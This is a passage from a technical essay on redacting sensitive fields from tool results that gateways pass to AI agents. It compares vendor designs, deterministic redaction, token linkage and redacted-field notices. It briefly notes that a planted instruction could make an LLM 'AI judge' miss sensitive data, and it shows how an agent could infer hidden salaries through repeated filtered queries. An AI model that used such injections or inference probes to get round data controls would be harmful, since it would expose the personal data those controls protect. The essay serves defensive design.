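Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies* also specifies that row rules apply before masks. But Snowflake doesn't let administrators use the same column as an input to both a row rule and a mask, so the finance department would need a separate column, such as `payee_type`, for the row rule.

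### Lists, open-ended maps and copies

A payment that covers several invoices may contain a list of lines, each with its own tax number. The function above gives all of these numbers the same path, `lines.tax_id`, so one entry in the hide-list applies to every line.

Maps with open-ended keys are harder, because nobody knows the field names in advance. Many business systems let users add their own fields:

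```json
"custom": {
  "cost_centre": "12",
  "Dana mobile": "555-0142"
}
```

Someone writing a hide-list can't anticipate a key like "Dana mobile", and masking its value would still reveal that Dana has a mobile number on file. Millstone and colleagues advise listing the permitted keys or keeping the whole map opaque. For the accounts agent, the company could keep `custom.cost_centre` readable and remove everything else in `custom`.

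The same value can also appear in several fields. Removing `counterparty.tax_id` doesn't change a `display_name` such as "Harbour Print Ltd (EX-4821-7730)" or a field that holds the bank's original message. As an extra check, the gateway could search the rest of the response for each value it removes. However, an exact search would miss "EX 4821 7730", and removing every match for a very short value would also remove unrelated text.

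Xia and Park measured this problem with 852 credentials planted in synthetic agent sessions. Replacing them with typed labels still left 23.5% exposed, because some appeared in pieces or inside other strings. The full version of SlotGuard also tracked links between a hidden value and its variants during the session and exposed none of the 852, but real sessions may contain variants that it would miss.

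Several tools may also return the same value. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every tool must apply its own filter, the number of places to forget one grows with the number of tools times the number of tables. Ten tools that each read 20 tables give 200 places to forget a filter, and a missing filter produces no error. This argument concerns filters that separate customers, but it also applies to field redaction. The paper's design limits excess personal data at the point where results leave the server.

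### Attachments, errors and other content

Stripping the tax number from a transaction achieves little if the gateway also returns the supplier's invoice as a PDF, which may show the same number. The gateway can redact the PDF only if it can read it.

When an organisation has turned on redaction for a service, Kindo blocks the entire result if any part contains binary data, audio or a type of content it doesn't recognise. It also fails the call if the redaction system is down. Blocking everything is less convenient than returning the result without the attachment, but an agent given a partial result might not realise that something was missing. Kindo reports a different reason for each kind of failure and tells developers not to retry, saying the result will be the same until someone changes the policy or uses a different tool. That advice makes more sense for a blocked attachment than for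 a temporary outage, when a later retry might succeed.

Kindo returns images unchanged because its redaction system finds no text in them. Many language models can read images, so a photograph of an invoice could reveal what Kindo would have removed from text. Kindo also leaves link addresses unchanged so that they keep working, but an address may contain a customer's email or account number. A company with sensitive scans would need to block images separately.

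For structured data, Kindo redacts text values at any depth. The documentation mentions only text, so an identifier stored as a number might pass.

Error messages need the same treatment as successful results. An accounting system might report "Could not parse tax_id 'EX-4821-7730'", revealing a value the policy hides. Kindo redacts error text for this reason. When OBPE refuses a call, it returns a general failure message without policy names or internal reasons. Zhu and colleagues recommend mapping backend failures to safe categories before writing them to the audit log, because raw error details can contain pieces of a record.

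### Redpanda's data policies

Redpanda, the company behind OBPE, offers many of these controls in a preview feature of its commercial gateway. Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* explains that an administrator chooses a tool and marks each field as keep, mask or drop. A mask can replace the whole value, show its first or last characters, hash it, or rewrite it with a regular expression. If several policies apply to a call, the gateway uses the most restrictive combination.

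By default, a policy is a hide-list, so unmarked fields pass through. The "Drop fields without policy" setting turns it into a show-list. For the accounts agent, an administrator could turn this setting on and mark the seven permitted fields as keep.

Redpanda's strict rules also protect against renamed fields, because the gateway denies a call if a strict rule can't find its field. If a developer renamed `tax_id` to `vat_number`, a strict rule on `tax_id` would stop the agent from reading transactions until someone updated the policy. But rules created in the visual form aren't strict by default, because some records may legitimately lack the field. A non-strict rule would let the renamed tax number reach the agent unless the policy used a show-list.

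Applying one policy to several tools can cause a similar leak. Suppose an administrator picks `user.email` from a lookup tool, and a search tool returns the same address as `contact.email`. The resulting rule misses the second path, so the address passes through. A rule for `$..email` would match `email` at any depth in both tools, but Redpanda doesn't allow such rules to be strict, so if one of the tools later renamed the field to `mail`, the address would get through without an error.

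Row filters are stricter about missing data. A filter that keeps payments with `payee_type == "company"` drops any record without a `payee_type`. But if the filter can't find the list of records it should check, it does nothing, so an administrator who wrote the wrong path to the list could believe the filter was working.

Redpanda's gateway denies calls when it can't enforce a rule. On customer-managed servers that use an older streaming method, results bypass the redaction step, so the gateway denies any call that needs redaction. If a tool responds by asking the user a question, the gateway generally blocks that response too, because it can't check the question's text.

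Administrators can test a policy on sample data before saving it. This preview uses the same code as live traffic and counts the fields it masked, dropped or left unchanged. A sample may not include every field a real response contains, so it helps to paste in a realistic record with a custom field and a second copy of the tax number. Administrators should also look for a "Not enforced here" badge, which means the gateway saves the rules without applying them.

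## Why redaction should be deterministic

Testing a redaction policy on a sample record proves little unless the gateway will treat the same record the same way later. Zhu and colleagues recommend deterministic redaction so that programs can treat what they receive as "stable and safe to display". Determinism makes the output stable, but its safety depends on the redaction rules, because a deterministic gateway could still return the tax number every time.

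### Decisions and replacements

"Deterministic" can describe the decision about what to hide or the text that replaces it. The decision is deterministic if the gateway hides the tax number in `tx_1042` every time the same agent reads that record under the same policy. The replacement is deterministic if the tax number `EX-4821-7730` always becomes the same token, such as `TAX_1`.

A system can make deterministic redaction decisions and still produce different text on each run. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that hides personal details in Greek hospital notes before a language model reads them. Its decisions are deterministic, but it replaces names and addresses with fictional ones drawn at random on each run. The researchers processed 500 synthetic notes twice and compared 14,661 results. Only 65 differed, all because of the random replacements, such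 as when a fictional value happened to match part of the real one.

The case for deterministic decisions is strong. Deterministic replacements are more of a trade-off, because they let a reader connect records.

### Testing, auditing and explaining a decision

If redaction is deterministic, a developer can store a record with its expected output and check after every change that the redactor still produces that output. A passing test is weaker evidence when decisions vary, because it shows only that the redactor worked that time. Rorris and colleagues build a test of this kind into their software, which processes a test document at start-up and stops if the result has changed.

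Deterministic redaction makes auditing easier. An investigator who knows which versions of the record and the policy were in use can rerun the redaction and see what the agent received. Without determinism, the company would have to keep a copy of every response, including anything the redactor missed. The gateway can also cache a redacted record, because rerunning the redaction would give the same result.

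Deterministic decisions are also easier to explain. Thornton and colleagues traced the mistakes that model-written labels caused in their clinic test by restoring the human labels one field at a time and rerunning each decision. Every mistake came from the list of permitted roles. This method would not have worked if the gate's answers had varied between runs.

### What an agent gains by asking again

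Repeating a call gains an agent nothing if the gateway always hides the same fields. Suppose instead that a redactor misses a value in 2% of calls, independently each time. The chance that the value gets through at least once in *n* calls is:

```
P(n)  = 1 − 0.98ⁿ
P(50) = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.364 ≈ 0.64
```

| Calls | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
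| 100 | 87% |

At OpenPort's reference limit of 240 calls a minute, an agent can make 50 calls in less than 13 seconds. It might also repeat a call innocently, for instance after a timeout.

The difference grows with the number of records. If each of the 230 unreconciled transactions for March has one sensitive value in its memo, a single read exposes about five of them. If the redactor's misses are independent on each read, 50 reads would expose about 146. A deterministic redactor that missed the same share of values would expose about five, even after 50 reads.

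Some values are harder to recognise than others, so real misses are not independent. Suppose a redactor always misses 1% of values, misses another 2% half the time, and catches the rest. It still misses 2% on average, but 50 reads would expose only about 3% of values. The 64% figure is therefore close to a worst case.

The mistakes in Rorris and colleagues' test were clustered in this way. Of the 271 identifiers that their software did not fully remove, 199 were hospital details, mostly names and addresses in letterheads. In 22 cases it missed a short brand name, and it would do so every time it processed the same letterhead.

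A deterministic rule with a gap leaks on every call. For example, a rule that expects hyphens in tax numbers will always let "EX 4821 7730" through. But anyone who notices the leak can reproduce it, fix the rule and confirm the fix, whereas an intermittent leak may not recur when a developer tries to reproduce it.

### Rules compared with models

SecureAuth's *Data Protection* describes a gateway that can use both kinds of redactor to filter what tools return to agents. An administrator can write a regular expression or give a plain-language instruction to a language model, which SecureAuth calls an "AI judge".

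| | Regular expression | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Values with a fixed format | Names, codenames and details in prose |
| Same text, same result | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Cost | No model call | One model call per active filter |
| Account number stored as a JSON number | Found if the pattern matches all of it | Never sent to the judge |
| Where the text goes | Stays in the gateway | Also goes to the model's provider |

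An AI judge reads text that an outsider may have written, so a planted instruction could make it report nothing. No text can make a regular expression ignore a match. SecureAuth recommends such patterns by default, but it overstates their reliability when it says that the content of a response can't evade them, because a telephone number written out in words would pass.

Language models do find many more identifiers in free text than regular expressions do. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested redactors on 100 real notes from a children's cancer service, with 5,322 marked identifiers. Regular expressions found 57.4% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0%. The model did especially well on identifiers that depend on context, such as pager numbers. It also hid more harmless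 text, with 88.3% of its redactions correct, against 96.4% for the regular expressions.

Results from other tests vary with the task. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Altalla' and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found about 83% of identifiers. Wiest and colleagues reported the same year that a version of Llama 3 removed 99.2% of the characters that identified patients in German letters, but Rorris and colleagues note that this test covered only a fixed set of patient details, such as name and address, and left out doctors' names and hospitals.

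Even a low miss rate can affect many documents. A tool that independently missed 2% of names would miss at least one in about 23% of documents containing 13 names each. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested redactors for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors make charging decisions without seeing information that suggests someone's race. A tool using GPT-5.4 missed at least one name in 22.8% of cases, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and Presidio in 71.3%.

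### How much a model's answers vary

Developers often try to make a model's answers repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls can still give different results. Palacios and colleagues explain that graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and that a provider may send identical requests to different hardware. One changed word early in a long answer can alter everything after it. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.8 on the service the researchers used, don't accept a temperature setting, and a provider can update a model without changing its name.

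How much the results vary between runs depends on the design. With one call per note and a prompt that described the hospital's own identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 98.1% of identifiers over five runs on ten notes, with almost no variation. But a stable total doesn't establish that each run missed the same 33 or so identifiers. If different runs missed different ones, repeated reads would still expose more.

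Adding a second model call made the results less stable. In one design, Sonnet searched its own output for missed redactions and rewrote the note. Incorrect redactions ranged from 532 to 1,524 over three runs on all 100 notes. In another design, a second model restored text it classified as wrongly redacted, and incorrect redactions ranged from 116 to 327 over five runs on ten notes.

Taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help either. When Thornton and colleagues combined five sets of document labels from Claude Sonnet 5 this way, the gate wrongly allowed 66 reads, compared with between 46 and 64 for the individual sets.

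Not every model-based redactor varies in this way. Rorris and colleagues' software uses neural networks to find names, but it runs them locally with a frozen configuration, and its decisions did not change between two test runs. Both runs used the same laptop, so the test doesn't show whether the results would be the same on other hardware.

### Using patterns and models together

The safest order is to strip the fields an agent doesn't need, apply patterns to the remaining text, and then use a model. A model is worth adding if the agent must read memos, because patterns miss names like Dana's. Vats and colleagues also found that rule-based detection was especially weak on highly sensitive information.

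SecureAuth runs all the regular expressions first, then sends the result to every judge at once. Each judge returns the exact strings to hide, and the gateway replaces every occurrence. This is safer than letting a model rewrite the text, because a judge can add redactions but cannot restore what a pattern removed. In call *t*, the gateway hides:

```
Hidden(t) = P ∪ M(t)
```

*P* is what the patterns find, which is always the same for the same text, and *M(t)* is what the model finds in that call. In the sample memo, a pattern for seven-digit telephone numbers would hide "555-0142" every time, but "Dana" would be hidden only when the model flagged it. Repeated calls might therefore eventually reveal the name, though they would never reveal the number.

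A gateway could remove the remaining variation by running the model once for each version of a memo, storing the strings it finds and reusing them. Any string the model missed would stay visible until someone corrected the error, but repeating the request would reveal nothing more. The gateway would need to run the model again whenever the memo, the model or the instruction changed.

The company also has to decide what happens when the model fails. By default, SecureAuth blocks the response if a judge fails, takes too long or receives more than 128 KiB of text. An administrator can choose to let such responses through, but an outsider could then bypass the judge by sending a very long support ticket.

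A second layer helps only if it looks for things the first layer misses. Rorris and colleagues added a separate final check for values with recognisable formats, such as telephone numbers and postcodes. It flagged only two of the 271 missed identifiers, because hospital names have no such format.

### When two masks overlap

Two deterministic masks can still give different results if the gateway applies them in a different order. Suppose one rule replaces telephone numbers and another replaces tax numbers:

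```
phone:  \d{3}-\d{4}       →  [PHONE]
tax:    EX-\d{4}-\d{4}    →  [TAX]
```

In these patterns, `\d` means any digit. The last part of `EX-4821-7730` happens to look like a telephone number, so the order matters:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Tax, then phone | `[TAX]` |
| Phone, then tax | `EX-4[PHONE]` |

In the second case, the phone rule redacts part of the tax number first, so the tax rule no longer matches it and the agent receives the number's first digit. SecureAuth doesn't specify the order in which separate filters run, so an administrator should put overlapping patterns in one filter, where they run in the order listed.

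OBPE sorts the masks by a fixed key in the schema, so the order in which someone wrote or loaded the rules doesn't matter. If one rule hides a whole value and another hides only part, OBPE applies the full redaction. Millstone and colleagues call the result a canonical order. A canonical order guarantees the same output each time but not a good one, since a schema that always put the phone rule first would always produce `EX-4[PHONE]`.

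Yashwant and colleagues' redactors instead find all the matches in the original text before replacing any. They sort the matches by starting position, putting the longer one first in a tie, and skip any that overlap one already chosen. The tax match starts earlier than the phone match, so the result is `[TAX]` whichever rule comes first.

A redactor that skips any match overlapping an earlier one can leave part of a value visible. If one detector finds "Anna Maria" and another finds "Maria Lopez" in the name "Anna Maria Lopez", the redactor skips the second match and leaves the surname visible. Merging overlapping matches and hiding everything they cover would avoid this.

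### Everything that can change the output

A gateway can promise the same output only for the same inputs, and the record is just one of them:

```
output = Redact(record, policy version, schema version, requester)
```

The requester matters because a finance director's agent may be allowed to see tax numbers that the reconciler must not see. If the gateway left the requester out of its cache key, it could give the reconciler a copy it had prepared for the director's agent.

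A schema change can alter the output even if the policy stays the same. In OBPE, a policy can permit a named group of fields, such as `summary`, and the schema defines which fields belong to that group. If a developer adds `counterparty.iban` to the group, agents whose policies permit `summary` can start receiving bank account numbers. Schema changes therefore need the same review as policy changes.

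Two agents may also be using different policy versions at the same time. SecureAuth loads its filters when an agent connects, so open sessions keep the old ones. An administrator who adds a filter for tax numbers in an emergency should also close those sessions. SecureAuth's filters can also depend on the caller's network address, which makes the address another input to redaction.

The log should record every version that affected a response. Rorris and colleagues' software does this by storing a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the complete configuration, for every document it processes.

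### What a repeated token reveals

Deterministic replacement hides a value but shows where it recurs. ENISA's *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques* (2022), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes three policies: always use the same token for a value, use the same token only within a limited scope, or use a different token every time. Suppose an agent reads three payments in March and a legal dispute in a separate task in April:

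| Record | Hidden tax number | Same token always | New tokens for each task | New token every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March payment 1 | `EX-4821-7730` | T7 | A1 | R1 |
| March payment 2 | `EX-4821-7730` | T7 | A1 | R2 |
| March payment 3 | `EX-1190-0265` | T3 | A2 | R3 |
| April legal dispute | `EX-4821-7730` | T7 | B1 | R4 |

If the gateway always replaces a supplier's name with the same token, such as T7, the agent can tell that one supplier received two of the payments and is now in a legal dispute. But if any record shows the supplier's name beside T7, the agent can identify the supplier in every other record with that token. If the gateway uses new tokens for each task, the agent can still group the March payments but can't use the token to link them to the dispute. If the gateway creates a new token every time it redacts the name, the agent can't use tokens to link any of the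 records.

How often a token appears can also reveal who it stands for. If the landlord is the only payee that the company pays exactly once a month, an agent with that information can look for the token with twelve evenly spaced payments a year. Security researchers call this frequency analysis. *Frequency-hiding Dependency-preserving Encryption for Outsourced Databases* (2016) defines the attacker as someone who knows how often each original value occurs and uses those counts to break the encryption.

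Frequency analysis has worked on deterministic encryption, which, like deterministic redaction, turns equal values into equal codes. *Enc2DB* (2024) reports that earlier experiments recovered original values using only the encrypted columns and public information. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* (2019) describes tests by Naveed and colleagues on encrypted medical records, using public data from government health services. It adds that success depends heavily on how well the outside information matches the hidden data.

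Fields with few possible values are especially easy to decode. If a gateway replaces "yes" and "no" with two fixed tokens, anyone who knows the answer in one record can work out the rest. The gateway should not tokenize such fields.

If the token is a plain hash, someone can also recover the original value by guessing. The sample tax numbers have eight digits, so an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and look for a match. ENISA considers plain hashes weak for this reason and recommends adding a secret key to the calculation. The key stops outsiders from testing guesses, but equal values still get equal tokens.

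### Choosing how long a token lasts

*BodhiPromptShield* starts a new set of random tokens for each session or task, because reusing a set can link repeated values. This removes the link through the token, but other fields can still connect the records. *PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that plan with a cloud-based model, measures what remains. Suppose someone uses a test to guess whether records from two sessions describe the same thing. If every combination of the fields visible in both sessions is equally likely, then:

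```
P(test says "same" | same record)
─────────────────────────────────────  ≤  number of combinations
P(test says "same" | different records)
```

If both sessions show only a country, with four equally common values, the ratio can't exceed 4. If both show an exact amount and date, there may be many thousands of combinations, and the limit offers little protection.

Free text can link records too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match people across two databases of text without real names. The method found up to 68% of the matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

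Realistic fictional names are meant to camouflage any real name that the redactor misses. If the fictional names changed on every read, an agent that read the same document twice could pick out the real name because it stayed the same. Repeated reads would also reveal the approximate value of randomly shifted dates. If the gateway moved a date by a new random amount of up to 30 days in either direction on each read, the average of 100 reads would usually fall within two days of the true date. The gateway should therefore choose random replacements once per task and keep them until the task ends.

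The reconciler doesn't use the tax number, so it doesn't need a token for it. An agent looking for duplicate supplier accounts needs to match tax numbers, but only during that task, so a token that lasts for one task is enough. A permanent token makes sense only if an agent has to follow the same supplier across tasks and the company accepts that anyone who sees the results can also follow that supplier.

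## Telling the caller which fields were redacted

When a gateway removes the tax number and the memo from a transaction, it can also tell the agent what is missing. The usual way is a redacted-field list, which gives the paths of the withheld fields next to the data. With the record shortened, a response might look like this:

```json
{
  "data": [{ "id": "tx_1042", "amount": "1840.00" }],
  "redacted_fields": ["counterparty.tax_id", "memo"]
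}
```

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts agent whether Harbour Print charged a late fee on this payment. The memo field contains "late fee waived", but the agent can't see it. Without a list of redacted fields, the agent might reply that nobody recorded anything about a late fee, or search other ledgers in vain. The list lets it tell the clerk that it isn't allowed to read the memo field. The clerk can then open the record or ask the finance department to give the agent access.

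A list of redacted fields is also safer than a marker such as `[REDACTED]`. The list sits outside the record, so a program is unlikely to mistake it for a value or save it over the real one.

The drawback of listing the redacted fields is that the list reveals information about data the agent isn't allowed to read. The list enters the model context, so the agent can repeat it to a customer, and someone who has taken control of the agent can study it. An agent that learns a field exists might also look for its value elsewhere. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Millstone and colleagues tested how such a list changes an agent's behaviour, so the case for providing one is based on reasoning rather than test results.

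### What OpenPort and OBPE do

In OpenPort, Zhu and colleagues say that a server that redacts fields should identify them to the agent using "non-sensitive identifiers", such as field paths. In specifications like this one, "should" rather than "must" means that a developer may depart from the rule for a good reason.

OpenPort doesn't specify where in the response the list of redacted fields belongs. Its standard success response has three parts, `ok`, `code` and `data`, and servers may add others. But OpenPort tells client programs to ignore parts they don't recognise, so an older client could drop the list. Developers should check that it reaches the model's context.

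OBPE gives the agent much less information. Its refusals include no reason, and Redpanda's production version also leaves stripped fields out of the tool's schema, so the reconciler has no sign that transactions ever had a tax number.

Removing the whole tax number field, instead of only its value, makes the agent unlikely to report that Harbour Print's number is blank. But if the clerk asks for the number, the agent may reply that the accounting system doesn't store tax numbers, which is also wrong.

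Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent may mistake a filtered view for a complete one, but that warning it may reveal that protected data exists. They don't offer a general way to choose between these risks. The choice is easier if nothing in the list of redacted fields depends on the hidden data.

### When the response names a field that the tool list omits

OpenPort requires the server to leave unauthorised fields out of the tool list but recommends naming redacted fields in responses, which can reveal the fields that the tool list omitted. For example, the reconciler might find no mention of `counterparty.tax_id` in the tool list, then read one transaction and learn that the field exists from the response's list of redacted fields.

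One rule covers the tool list and the other covers data, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Zhu and colleagues want fields left out of the tool list because schemas and error messages can reveal sensitive ones to an attacker, and that reason applies equally to a list of redacted fields. Where the rules would lead to different choices, the one that says "must" should take precedence. The phrase "non-sensitive identifiers" lets a developer leave out a path that is itself sensitive.

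A company can settle the matter by deciding in advance how to treat each field:

| Treatment | In the tool's output schema | In the redacted-field list | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | No | `amount` |
| Withheld openly | No | Yes | `counterparty.tax_id` |
| Withheld secretly | No | No | `fraud_review.status` |

Naming the tax number field reveals very little, because everybody knows that suppliers have tax numbers. Naming `fraud_review.status` reveals to a dishonest supplier that the company keeps fraud reviews in this system. The gateway has to name a given field either for every record or for none. If it named `fraud_review.status` only for suppliers under review, the list of redacted fields would identify them.

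Zhu and colleagues publish representative checks for outside testers. One confirms that the tool list omits restricted fields, but none covers the redacted-field list, so a company would have to write its own check for that list.

### What a list can reveal about hidden values

A safe list is identical for any two records that look the same to the agent. If *o*₁ and *o*₂ are records, *p* is the policy and *F* is the list, the rule is:

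```
visible(o₁, p) = visible(o₂, p)  ⇒  F(o₁, p) = F(o₂, p)
```

This applies to the list a property called noninterference, which means that nothing a caller can observe depends on the hidden data.

A list that depends only on the schema and the policy always follows this rule. Every response to the reconciler would list `counterparty.tax_id` and `memo`, whether or not the records had those fields.

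The redaction function in the section on removing fields breaks the rule because it adds a path to *F* only when it finds that field in the record, so the list reveals which records have a memo. That may be harmless for memos, but in payroll, a field such as `wage_garnishment.court` would exist only for employees whose wages a court has ordered the company to withhold. Listing the field reveals who has the debt, even though the gateway removed the court's name.

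Each optional field reveals at most one bit of information on average, because it is either present or absent. If a fraction *q* of records have the field, the average is:

```
H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)
```

When half the employees have the field, *H* is exactly one bit. When 1% have it, *H* is only about 0.08 bits, because the list reveals almost nothing about the other 99%. This low average hides how much leaks about an employee who does have a garnishment, since the list fully reveals that they have one.

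Paths can reveal more than whether a field exists:

| Entry in the list | What it reveals | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| `memo`, only for records that have one | Whether this record has a memo | `memo`, with every response |
| `cards[2].number` | The customer has at least three cards, because numbering starts at zero | `cards[].number`, for every customer |
| `diagnoses.HIV.date` | The diagnosis | `diagnoses`, for every patient, with the whole map removed |
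| `memo`, only when a mask found a telephone number | The memo contains something that looks like a telephone number | "`memo` may be masked", with every response |
| `salary`, only when it exceeds €100,000 | The salary exceeds €100,000 | `salary`, for every employee, with every salary withheld |

Removing the position from `cards[2].number` hides how many cards the customer has, but the gateway must also list the path for customers with no cards, because omitting it would reveal that they have none.

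The diagnosis example needs a change to the record as well as to the list. If the gateway removes only the date, the agent still receives this:

```json
"diagnoses": { "HIV": {} }
```

Here the name of the field is the secret, so the gateway has to remove everything under `diagnoses`.

Records with several possible structures can cause the same kind of leak. Suppose payments to companies have a `tax_id` and payments to individuals have a `national_id`, and the agent isn't allowed to know whether a payee is a company or an individual. The list should then name both fields every time.

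A developer can test for all of these leaks by deleting or changing every hidden value in a record, running the redactor on the original and altered versions, and comparing the complete responses. Any difference means that something hidden affected the output. The test is much more useful if redaction is deterministic, because random differences would otherwise obscure the leaks.

A fixed list of redacted fields doesn't reveal whether Harbour Print has a tax number, which is right because the agent isn't entitled to that information. The list does show that the field is hidden, which is enough to stop the agent from reporting the number as missing.

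A fixed list still shows the names of the withheld fields, and an attacker could use them to decide what to look for. The company can replace a revealing name with a general label such as "compliance data", as long as it uses the label for every record.

### Counting what the gateway removed

A notice about missing rows can be more dangerous than one about missing fields, especially if it includes a count. In July 2025, a flaw of this kind in the business platform ServiceNow became public as CVE-2025-3648. Researchers at the security company Varonis had found that, under some access rules, users who weren't allowed to see any rows in a table could still see how many rows the rules had removed. By adding filters and watching the count change, a user could work out what the hidden rows contained. ServiceNow has since added access rules that control who can use such filters on a field.

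The same thing could happen in the accounts example. Suppose the agent can't read payroll, but it can send a filter to the payroll ledger, and the gateway reports how many matching rows it removed:

```
employee = 'Dana' AND salary >= 65536
→ 0 rows returned, 1 row removed by policy
```

Dana therefore earns at least €65,536. Each further query can halve the remaining range by testing its midpoint. If Dana's salary is a whole number of euros below 131,072, the agent can find it in at most 17 queries, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. At 20 calls an hour, a strict rate limit for an accounts agent, this would take less than an hour.

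Dropping the number from the notice wouldn't help, because the caller can answer the question about Dana just as well from "Some rows were removed" as from "1 row removed". Even without a notice, an ordinary count of matching rows can leak hidden values.

The gateway can avoid the problem by describing what the agent may read instead of what the gateway removed. It could attach "Results cover only ledgers L1 and L2" to every response, even when it removed nothing. This notice makes clear that a total isn't company-wide, and its wording doesn't depend on what payroll contains.

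### Changing a query or refusing it

*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) named two ways of handling a query for more data than the user may see. Under a Truman model, the system restricts the query to permitted data without telling the user. The name comes from *The Truman Show*, whose hero doesn't know that his world is staged. Under a non-Truman model, the system refuses the query.

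If *D* is the whole database, *D*ᵤ is the part the user may see and *Q* is the user's query, a Truman system runs a changed query *Q*ₛ such that:

```
Qₛ(D) = Q(Dᵤ)
```

*Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, by Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, gives the example of a student who asks for the highest grade in her course and gets her own highest grade, because she isn't allowed to see anyone else's. The toy-department average that INGRES gave Adams was misleading in the same way. A non-Truman system rejects such questions and gives only answers that are correct for the whole database.

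By this definition, OBPE follows a Truman model for most reads because it narrows queries and removes fields. OpenPort mixes the two models, refusing queries that cover too many days but redacting fields from queries it allows.

A strictly non-Truman gateway would have to refuse every `list_transactions` call from the reconciler, since the response normally includes tax numbers, unless the agent could name the fields it wanted and left out the forbidden ones. A redacted-field list is a workable compromise because the agent gets an altered answer but also a description of how it differs from the full one.

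A non-Truman system also needs a test for which queries to accept. Rizvi and colleagues give each user a set of permitted views, and accept a query if the system can answer it fully from those views. The stricter version requires this for every possible state of the database, while the looser version requires it only for states in which the user's views look as they do now. Either way, the decision depends only on the query, the rules and data the user can already see, so a refusal reveals nothing about hidden records. However, according to Kanza and colleagues, no program can decide every case of this test, even for ordinary relational databases.

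Kanza and colleagues work with XML, a format for nested data, and write rules that state what to conceal. This one hides which student received which grade, except from the student concerned:

```
for //Student[not(SID=$userid)] exclude /Grade
```

Their rules can hide a connection between two records while leaving both readable. For example, a company might let staff list all employees and all departments but not see who works where. A connection counts as concealed only if at least two possible answers fit everything the user has been allowed to see.

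A redacted-field list can easily expose such a connection. Suppose some payments have a `linked_dispute` field that points to a lawsuit. If the gateway lists the field as redacted only for those payments, the agent can tell which payments are in dispute. Kanza and colleagues want to conceal both the presence and the absence of a connection, which the gateway can do by listing the field for every payment.

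They also distinguish queries that are safe for the current document from queries that are safe for every document with the same schema. Checking against the current document allows more queries but makes the decision depend on the data. Choosing between a list of redacted fields for each record and a fixed list involves much the same trade-off.

### Refusing or lying

Research on controlled query evaluation also considers systems that deliberately return false answers. A component called a censor checks each true answer before the user sees it, then lets it through, refuses to answer or changes it.

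Suppose the company wants to hide the fact that a supplier is under investigation for fraud, and the agent asks about Harbour Print. The table compares three ways of responding:

| Truth | Refuse only when the answer is yes | Always refuse | Always answer no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | Refused | Refused | "No" |
| Not under investigation | "No" | Refused | "No" |

The first method reveals the secret, because the agent can infer from a refusal that the supplier is under investigation. The second is safe, but it also withholds the harmless answer that a supplier is not under investigation.

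A censor that lies has to protect every "either this or that" combination of secrets as well as the individual secrets. Suppose the agent asks whether Harbour Print is under investigation, then asks the same about another supplier, Northgate, and gets "no" both times. If it then asks whether at least one of them is under investigation and the censor truthfully answers "yes", the agent knows that the censor lied earlier. A censor that can choose between lying and refusing can sometimes give more true answers than one restricted to either method.

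*Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the schema, the policy and the censor's algorithm, but not the data. This assumption is sensible for agents too, because an employee may know the rules, and anyone can guess that a company hides salaries. Against such an attacker, the censor must give the same answers as it would for some other dataset that contains no secrets.

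Their censor also keeps a record of earlier questions and answers truthfully for as long as it can, a property called the "longest honeymoon". Suppose the policy lets the agent learn either that Dana is Harbour Print's contact or that Harbour Print is under investigation, but not both. The censor confirms whichever fact the agent asks about first and hides the other.

To do this, the system needs a complete history and must treat two agents that share what they learn as one. Bonatti and colleagues show that an ordinary database query can handle yes-or-no questions under this scheme, at least for the simple logical language they study. Questions that return lists are much harder in general.

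In this system, the censor's false answers leave out true facts but never add invented ones. Silently stripping a field does the same thing, so a company that removes memos without notice is in effect lying. That can be justified for a fraud investigation. But an accounts clerk who only wants to know about a late fee may act on the agent's answer, so it is better to tell the clerk that the memo is unavailable.

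### Explaining a refusal

The same problem arises when a gateway refuses a whole call. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) studies how to give users useful feedback without disclosing the security policy. Feedback especially helps when access depends on circumstances a user may not think of, such as the time of day.

Know, a system built by Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004), has a second policy that controls what its explanations may reveal about the access policy. It represents access rules as diagrams of yes-or-no tests and uses cost functions to choose among suggestions for getting access. For the reconciler, a second policy might let the gateway explain the 31-day limit but not a block on a ledger involved in a lawsuit.

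If the gateway explained every refusal except those caused by lawsuits, callers could infer a lawsuit from a missing explanation. It should therefore return the same unexplained message for several ordinary refusals as well.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes an agent that checks the work of other agents and gives detailed reasons for its denials. In one example, a hospital administrator asks for a patient's laboratory results, and GuardAgent denies the request because administrators can't access the `lab` database. It can also list the forbidden databases and columns for use in later steps.

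A correct list of this kind depends on the question and the user's role, not on the patient's results, but it can still gradually reveal the policy. The hospital data in the researchers' test has ten relevant databases, so a user who received these reasons could learn a good deal about the rules with ten well-chosen questions. That seems acceptable in a hospital, where staff should know which records are off limits to them, but it would be riskier for an agent that talks to the public.

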